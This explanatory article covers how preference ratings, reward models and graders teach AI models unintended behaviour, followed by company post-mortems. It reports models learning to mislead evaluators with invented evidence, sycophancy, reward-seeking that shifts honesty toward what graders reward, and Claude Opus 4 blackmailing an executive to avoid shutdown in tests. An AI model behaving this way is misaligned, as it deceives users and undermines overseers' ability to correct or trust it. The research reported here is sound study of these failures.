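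People may also choose differently when they know that an AI will learn from their choices. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though accepting any offer above zero would earn them more money in that round.

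Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, analysed the choices of 213 people who received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10 from an AI or another person. About half learned beforehand that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this during the game.

Participants who were training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did, but the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference, so participants were not simply punishing machines.

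Participants gave up real money, but very little. The researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it. Rejecting $3 cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might act differently if more money were at stake.

Participants in this experiment may have been training the AI to make better offers to themselves. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told one group that only other people would meet the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group. This is good evidence that personal gain was not the only motive, although some participants may have hoped that others would do the same for them.

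Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same general pattern in five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (PNAS). People changed their choices to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

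### What the participants intended

The researchers did not ask participants about their motives or strategies. The obvious interpretation is that people accepted a cost because they wanted to make the AI fair, but Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggested that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said.

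Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate intuition from deliberate calculation in three further experiments. This time the AI would learn how to respond to proposals, and some participants would later make proposals to it. By accepting low offers, these participants would get money immediately and might also train the AI to accept low offers from them later. People still rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that participants relied more on intuition than on calculation.

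The result is strong evidence against calculated self-interest but weaker evidence against deliberation. Someone who thought through the consequences and decided that a fair AI matters more than a few cents would make the same choices as someone who rejected unfair offers without thinking.

Another possible explanation is the webcam picture in the 2023 experiments, which only the people training an AI saw. It may have made them feel watched, and people who feel watched might behave more fairly even if they have no wish to teach anything. The researchers could test this by showing another group the same picture and saying that the experiment was recording their choices for research only.

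### Would the lesson work?

Participants in the 2023 experiments had no good way to predict what the AI would learn from their rejections, because the researchers did not tell them how it would learn. The same rejection can have opposite effects, depending on the aim of the training.

| What training rewards the AI for | Likely effect of rejecting low offers |
|---|---|
| Keeping as much money as possible when it makes offers | It makes higher offers if people reject enough of the low ones |
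| Leaving the other player with as little as possible | It makes more low offers, since a rejected offer leaves the player with nothing |
| Copying the participant's responses | It rejects low offers itself |

Even with the first aim, a sacrifice may achieve nothing. Suppose the AI can offer $2 or $5, and people always accept $5. The fair offer of $5 leaves the AI with $5. If people accept 80% of the $2 offers, each one earns it an average of 0.8 × $8 = $6.40. If they accept only 70%, the average is still $5.60, so the extra rejections cost people money without changing which offer earns the AI more. The fair offer becomes more profitable only when people accept fewer than 62.5% of the $2 offers. A person who wants to teach fairness would have to know both the AI's aim and how other people are responding.

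These two experiments measured people's choices, so they don't show whether an AI trained on those choices would make fairer offers. Participants also made their choices before interacting with any AI trained on those choices, so they could not adjust their teaching in response to its behaviour.

People who deliberately teach an AI do sometimes get the effect they want, but they don't necessarily teach it anything good. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users intentionally taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Unlike the people in the ultimatum game, Tay's users could read its public messages and see almost at once whether their efforts were working.

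Developers who want to learn how people normally behave must decide whether to tell them that their choices will train an AI. People who know may choose based on how they want the AI to act, whereas people who don't know choose more typically, but they lose the chance to decide what to teach it. Which data is better depends on its use. A company that wants to predict which offers people will accept needs data on their usual behaviour, while one that wants an AI to follow people's ideas of fairness may prefer the choices they make when they know it will learn from them.

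Telling people that the training has ended may not restore their usual behaviour either. In the PNAS study, participants could return to play after learning that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before, or at least believed they had, kept to their changed pattern of choices, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit.

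## What do models learn from ratings that the raters did not intend?

When raters compare two chatbot answers, they usually say only which one they prefer, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model tries, including answers nobody has rated. A model can learn things the raters never meant to teach it, both because of how their choices become scores and because of what those choices happen to favour.

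### How choices become scores

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score, r, and that the answer with the higher score is more likely to win a comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

How often one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins 88%. The formula also works backwards, so if 73% of raters prefer A to B, A's score should be about one point higher.

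The reward model learns to produce these scores from the text of an answer. Training adjusts it to reduce the average of this number over all the comparisons:

−log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

A reward model's training loss on a pair of answers is 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. If chosen answers have headings more often than rejected ones, scoring headings highly will reduce the loss, whether or not any rater cared about headings.

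Reinforcement learning then changes each answer's probability in proportion to exp(r/β), where β is again the penalty for changing the model. Suppose that a share p of raters prefer A to B and the reward model captures this exactly. Combining the two formulas gives:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If 60% of raters prefer A, training multiplies the model's odds of choosing A over B by 1.5 when β is 1, but by about 58 when β is 0.1. At the lower value, a model that used to give the two answers equally often would choose A 98% of the time. The raters said only which answer they liked better, not that the model should almost never give the other one.

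### Raters who want different things

The Bradley-Terry model treats every choice as a slightly unreliable judgement of the same underlying quality. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters have different aims. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. They proved that, with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that averages how often each answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, with all pairs of answers compared equally often.

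Suppose a chatbot can give a short, a detailed or a rambling answer. Sixty percent of the raters rank the short answer first, the detailed one second and the rambling one last. The other 40% rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the short one last. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each answer to each alternative.

| Answer | Against short | Against detailed | Against rambling | Total |
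|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Detailed | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Rambling | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Raters prefer the short answer to each of the other two by 60 to 40, but the detailed answer has a higher total share across its two comparisons because every rater prefers it to the rambling one. The reward model therefore scores the detailed answer highest. The Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to these shares, implies that 58% of raters prefer the detailed answer to the short one, when only 40% do.

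A rater who picks a short answer over a detailed one cannot tell from that comparison that the detailed answer will win overall. It wins because of other comparisons, which involve a rambling answer that nobody likes best. If the company left the rambling answer out, the short answer would win.

The result could be a good compromise, since the detailed answer is nobody's last choice, while the short answer is the last choice of 40% of the raters. But a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the difference matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications and learns from its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather read about topics other than Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most students slightly and badly harms the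 few who need the money.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example with three answers, suppose the 60% claim to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one. The detailed answer's total falls to 0.8, the rambling answer's rises to 1.0, and the short answer wins with 1.2. These raters would get the answer they want by misreporting their preference between the other two. Dishonest raters who know the rule therefore have more influence than honest raters who don't know it.

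Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagree. The researchers tested this on data that mixed the choices of raters judging helpfulness with the choices of raters judging harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. This could warn a developer when a single score would hide a disagreement, but the developer would still have to decide whose preference to follow.

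### Agreement with the user

Raters with the same aim can still share a bias. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data in 2023 and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Probably few of these raters wanted a chatbot that agrees with people's mistakes. Some may have shared the user's view, and others may not have had time to check it.

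Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns this bias into more agreement with false claims. If p is the chance that the model agrees with a particular false claim before training, the change is proportional to:

p × (1 − p) × (average of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers − average of exp(r/β) for correcting answers)

Suppose every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting answer, and β is 0.25. A model that agreed with the false claim 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time afterward, while one that started at 1% would end at 7%. The same bias in the ratings therefore increases false agreement more on questions where the model was already unsure.

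To check whether training will make a model agree more with users' mistakes, a developer might compare the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. This works when training pressure is weak, but under strong pressure a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others, so agreement can increase even if correcting answers score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often gave agreement higher scores, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. A developer who did this would still need to check that the bias had not moved to another trait, a problem that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

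*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. A rater may have many reasons for a choice, but the data records only the choice, and models easily learn to agree with users because agreement tends to accompany answers that seem good. This argument is convincing against collecting more of the same data, but less so against collecting better data. If raters checked the facts and reliably chose corrections, agreeing with a false claim would no longer earn a higher score, which would remove the cause of the problem according to Shapira and colleagues' analysis.

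### Length and favourite words

Raters often choose longer answers, which may contain more useful information. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), being "longer and more detailed" was among the ten strongest predictors of which answer people preferred in a collection of Reddit responses. But a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra length adds nothing. In one experiment by Singhal and colleagues, the reward model was trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the language model trained with it learned to write long answers of lower quality.

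Ratings may also explain why chatbots overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked two versions of a small Llama model to continue 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020. The first had only its initial training, while the second had also learned from human preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The second version had also been trained in other ways, including to follow instructions, so the comparison does not prove that ratings caused the increases.

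The researchers therefore tested whether people prefer text that contains such words. They had the model write many abstracts from the same notes and selected 30 pairs, similar in length, in which one abstract had far more of these words. They left out "delve" and other notorious examples. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the words.

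This small preference could be due to chance. The main significance test makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treated all the ratings as independent although each person gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allowed for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate was again 52.4%, but its reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the estimate only about one and a half standard errors above an even split.

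If the preference is real, training could magnify it, even though it is so weak that a rater would hardly notice it, let alone intend to teach it. With 52.4% in favour, the odds of the preferred version rise by only a tenth when β is 1, but they become almost seven times as high when β is 0.05.

"Nuanced" doesn't fit this explanation. It was the word that increased most, but participants seemed to slightly dislike it. When the abstract with more favoured words included "nuanced", they chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, but they had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

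They also can't say why raters would like these words. Younger people may favour them, or the words may be more common in some raters' dialects. Raters skimming an unfamiliar text may also take certain words as a sign of quality. In that case, the rating task itself would create a preference that the same people might not have when reading for their own purposes.

### What preference datasets reward

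Researchers can test whether raters favor agreement, length or particular words only if they think of those features first. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding whatever distinguishes the answers people chose. It converts both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their content and subtracts one list from the other. A small network then represents the difference using, on average, four of 32 possible features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words. A regression then estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length stays the same.

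The researchers applied this to seven widely used datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results in percentage points. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare answers from different models. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about people's values.

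| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

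The sustainability result shows how far a model's lesson can be from what raters meant. The raters seem unlikely to have been hostile to environmental concerns, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability simply wasn't relevant to the questions. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel and rejects an answer about eco-friendly ones wants their question answered. A reward model could instead learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even when the question calls for it.

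Raters rejected uncertain answers in the HH-RLHF dataset, which carries a similar risk. They may have wanted direct help where it was possible, but a model could learn to sound certain even when it isn't. Earlier research found that training on this dataset makes models overconfident.

In the LMArena data, people often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that correctly refused it. Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores did not fall measurably. A company could therefore correct this problem by reversing relatively few choices, but it would have to discover the problem first.

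Different groups of raters also teach models opposite preferences. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Reddit users preferred answers with a critical stance, while raters in Community Alignment did not. Developers often combine such datasets, and the group that made each choice becomes another hidden context because the reward model usually doesn't receive this information. Even within Community Alignment, an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists, although raters overall strongly preferred lists.

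Raters seem to have some idea of why they chose an answer. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices, and a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features found in the corresponding pairs of answers. At least one feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that were absent from the pair. This shows that many raters could name a real difference between the answers, but not that the difference caused their choice. Movva and colleagues note the same limitation for the features in their results.

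### Wrong answers that convince people

Training on ratings can also make it harder for people to judge a model's answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this without trying to make a model deceptive. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

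The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward model based on choices from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this as a stand-in for human judgement because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

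Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers to the reading questions and ten students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training | Rise in answers judged correct |
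|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 40.8% | 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The evaluators approved more answers after the models were trained, but the models had barely become more accurate. In the first experiment, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, which is worse than chance.

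The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests. Nobody had asked for either behavior, but the training rewarded whatever looked correct, and on hard questions it was apparently easier to make answers look better than to make them right.

These models had only seven billion weights, and the evaluators worked under strict time limits, so the error rates may not apply to current models or to careful experts. The programming experiment also used simple tests instead of ratings. But real raters have limited time too. If a company asked people like these evaluators to rate the trained models for another round of training, it would get more mistaken ratings than before.

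### Thumbs-up for harmful conversations

Users also rate answers, and they may not know whether a conversation has done them good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. Examples include confirming a user's belief that spies are following them, or dictating every message the user sends to a partner. Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe kind, the potential to distort a person's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them.

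The researchers also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

In conversations with signs that harm had already occurred, users who had acted against their own values or judgement gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, often after expressing regret with words such as "it wasn't me". Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but not harm that they mistake for help.

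The study doesn't prove that users liked these conversations because of the disempowering parts. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who ask for help with a personal crisis may be especially grateful for any sympathetic answer, although the researchers found the same pattern across topics.

A company's reward model may also score replies differently from how its users rate them. The researchers invented 360 conversations likely to provoke disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring reply did not much change how common disempowering replies were. So Anthropic's reward model did not favor disempowering replies the way users' thumbs-up ratings seemed to, but it didn't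 reliably select against them either.

### When models learn about the grader

Companies also train models with automatic graders, such as programs that test code. A model can learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, even when the user or developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this "reward-seeking". In one test, the model replied "4" when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

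In that case the model's written reasoning mentioned the grader. But a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, so the researchers needed another way to measure reward-seeking. They used two ways of repeating an operation in Python, loops and list comprehensions. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that graders reward comprehensions while another authority, such as the developer, prefers loops. A second copy read the opposite. They then measured:

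grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap. Comparing two copies cancels out any general tendency to use comprehensions.

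The researchers tested several versions of a model saved during an OpenAI o3 training run that was meant only to improve the model's abilities. The gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer, the gap stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

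The same thing happened in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version's decision to keep or break its promise depended much more than the early version's on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. A developer who saw the late version behave honestly in a test might conclude that training had made it honest, when it had partly learned to do what it thought graders rewarded. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of such evaluations.

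Two checks suggest that the method measures something real. It gave a gap of 86 points for a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat and 33 for the original model. It also identified which authority each of three other models had been trained to please. In an online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one reader doubted that invented documents would fool more capable models. The concern is reasonable, since Jose and Stastny found that a model could repeat the claims in such documents without acting on them. The tested versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the gap in a released model could differ. The evidence supports Apollo Research's conclusion that reinforcement learning "can increase" reward-seeking, but not a stronger claim.

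### Can written principles replace raters?

Developers can rely less on raters by writing principles for how a model should behave and having another AI model judge its answers against them. According to Sharma and colleagues, companies now often also train models on artificial examples generated from written principles, though human feedback remains central.

A written principle can tell a model to correct false claims even if users would rather hear agreement. Developers can also read it, argue about it and change it, whereas a model can learn from ratings that headings are good without anyone having written that rule down. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further and argues that rules about what a model must not do are in principle better than preferences. It supports this with theory and a reading of earlier results, not with a new experiment.

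Rules work best where people can say what counts as a mistake. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that developers turn to preferences for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. The rule "be kind" doesn't settle which tone is kinder, so a person or an AI model still has to judge, and the model may have learned its idea of kindness from people's ratings. Principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict, and combining judgements about them creates the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, whether people or AI models make the judgements.

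An AI judge can also reward things that the people who wrote its instructions did not intend. Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to decide whether replies were disempowering. On reviewing its decisions, they found that it sometimes treated replies differently for no apparent reason. In other cases, two replies gave identical advice and the judge preferred one only because it added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained with this judge could learn to add the phrase and still make people's decisions for them.

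## What did AI companies find when their models changed in ways they had not planned?

Researchers who run experiments on unintended lessons usually know what they are looking for, while companies often have to start from complaints about a model that people already use. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each published explanations of unplanned behaviour in their own models. These explanations show how well developers understand their influence in practice, but each company investigated itself, and outsiders can check only part of what it found.

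### OpenAI's goblins

Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt told the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor who undercut pretension. OpenAI also rewarded the model during training for adopting this style. OpenAI meant to train only a style, but its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that the company "unknowingly" gave especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures.

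After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

Users noticed a change, but they complained that the model was too familiar. OpenAI responded by checking for verbal habits, and it included these two words because a safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and asked for the words to be added. One person could hardly have detected the rise from their own chats. OpenAI doesn't give the original rate, but if one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin, someone who read 20 answers a day would have seen one about every 500 days before the change and every 182 days after it.

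The numbers did not alarm OpenAI. About four months later, staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for a cause. Answers written with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers.

This doesn't show that training was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language could bring out goblins by itself. OpenAI therefore compared answers the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins and some of which didn't. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. This is fairly direct evidence, since reinforcement learning uses these scores to adjust the model's weights. But the reward may have favoured whimsical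 answers in general, which often mention goblins. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test.

The reward applied only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in answers without it. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of answer. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy answers to the others. It also suggested that a feedback loop could strengthen the habit, in which the reward makes the model use a word more often and fine-tuning on some of the model's own answers then increases its use further. Mentions would also have risen in both kinds of answer if something else in training had encouraged goblins everywhere. A second training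 run without the Nerdy reward could have ruled this out.

GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit did not depend on the prompt. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words. The data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

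OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It did all this at about the same time, so a later fall in mentions of goblins would not show which step mattered most. For GPT-5.5, it also used the system prompt of Codex, its programming assistant, to instruct the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted this instruction on 28 April, a day before OpenAI published its explanation. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that public interest in the instruction prompted the explanation.

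OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can check whether GPT-5.5 still tends to mention goblins. People outside the company cannot repeat the training to find out why.

The nearest outsiders have come is an experiment on smaller models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that always contained "goblin", using one system prompt throughout. They repeated this with 15 system prompts and three other habits, which gave 120 models, and measured how far each habit stayed with its prompt:

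narrowness = rate of the habit under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The goblin habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but some other prompts mostly contained it. Habits tended to spread less when the training prompt put the model further from its usual state, as measured by its activations before training. The correlation between this distance and how contained a habit stayed was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

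These results support OpenAI's claim that a habit learned under one prompt can appear under others. They also make the Nerdy case slightly puzzling. Narrowness was about 62 percentage points when the training prompt contained a playful persona, so a distinctive personality should have kept the goblins fairly well confined to its own answers. Perhaps the goblins spread more through OpenAI's reuse of the model's own answers than through direct transfer. But the two kinds of training may spread habits differently, because Zhao and colleagues trained on examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's reward only made it more likely.

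### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the aim was to make the default personality more intuitive and effective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI wrongly expected the effect to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. This is a rare case in which a company has disclosed what it predicted.

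The new version of GPT-4o flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user said they had stopped taking medication to pursue a spiritual journey, the model replied that it was proud of them, according to Ynetnews' *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o’s overly obedient behavior*.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users noticed within days, and VentureBeat reported complaints from several, including Emmett Shear, who had briefly run the company. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

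Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

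The trial with users was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update included a new reward based on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get a thumbs-up should do well on that measure even if its answers have become worse. The testers' impressions did not come from these ratings, which was a reason to give them more weight.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), who had criticised this account as "relatively thin", welcomed OpenAI's second, more complicated one. OpenAI normally tests many small changes separately and then combines them. Each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

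For example, suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. With any one change, the frank answer would still lead by 0.6 points, so testing each change separately would reveal nothing alarming. With all three, the flattering answer would lead by 0.2 points, and training would make the model more flattering.

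The explanation is plausible, especially since raters tend to favour agreement, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and reported no experiment confirming it. Restoring the old model ended the problem, which shows that the update was responsible but not which part of it. To separate the effects of the three changes, OpenAI would need to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measure sycophancy in all of them. The role of memory is especially uncertain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

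OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good. This last change addresses the mistake in April more directly than a new test does, because OpenAI may have no test for the next unplanned change.

### xAI's Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. The company traced Grok's best-known failures of 2025 to its instructions rather than its training. Such failures are in principle easier to explain, because people can read the instructions.

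In February 2025, users read Grok's published system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it. xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

In May, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification", according to Mother Jones's article on the goblins. This explanation leaves open whether the employee understood what changing the prompt would do. They may have got roughly the effect they wanted. If so, xAI failed to control an employee who controlled the model quite successfully. Mother Jones objects that a chatbot should not be so easy to manipulate if the company cares about safety.

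The July failure is more relevant to what developers can predict. xAI said it wanted Grok to give helpful and truthful answers, but on 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages. Users reported the messages, and xAI later thanked them, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company had updated some of the code behind Grok's account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, and the update was active for 16 hours. xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July.

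The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which let people manipulate it, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. On 12 July, xAI said more specifically that the update had accidentally restored old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts and made it susceptible to extremist views in them. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

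The two explanations are compatible, since the old instructions could have made Grok too compliant. xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of the code change, but the model could still have affected the result. A different model with the same instructions might have been rude without becoming antisemitic. Giving several models the same posts, with and without the old instructions, would show how much the model and the instructions each contributed.

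xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new system prompt. Publication had worked in February because the faulty line was in the text that users could read. It would be less useful against a repeat of July, when, according to xAI, the instructions came from code that ran before the chatbot received a post.

### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless, mostly through ordinary conversations. In 2025, it tested whether the models would still behave well when working on their own with tools. In one test, Claude Opus 4 managed the email of a fictional company and discovered that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a blackmail rate of up to 96%.

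Anthropic found this problem itself and published it, so the case did not depend on complaints from users. But the company did not know at first why the model behaved this way, and its explanation appeared only in May 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical account of the work, considered three possible causes:

- Safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
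- Training meant to improve other abilities had caused it as a side effect.
- The model had learned the tendency from its initial training text, and later safety training had failed to correct it.

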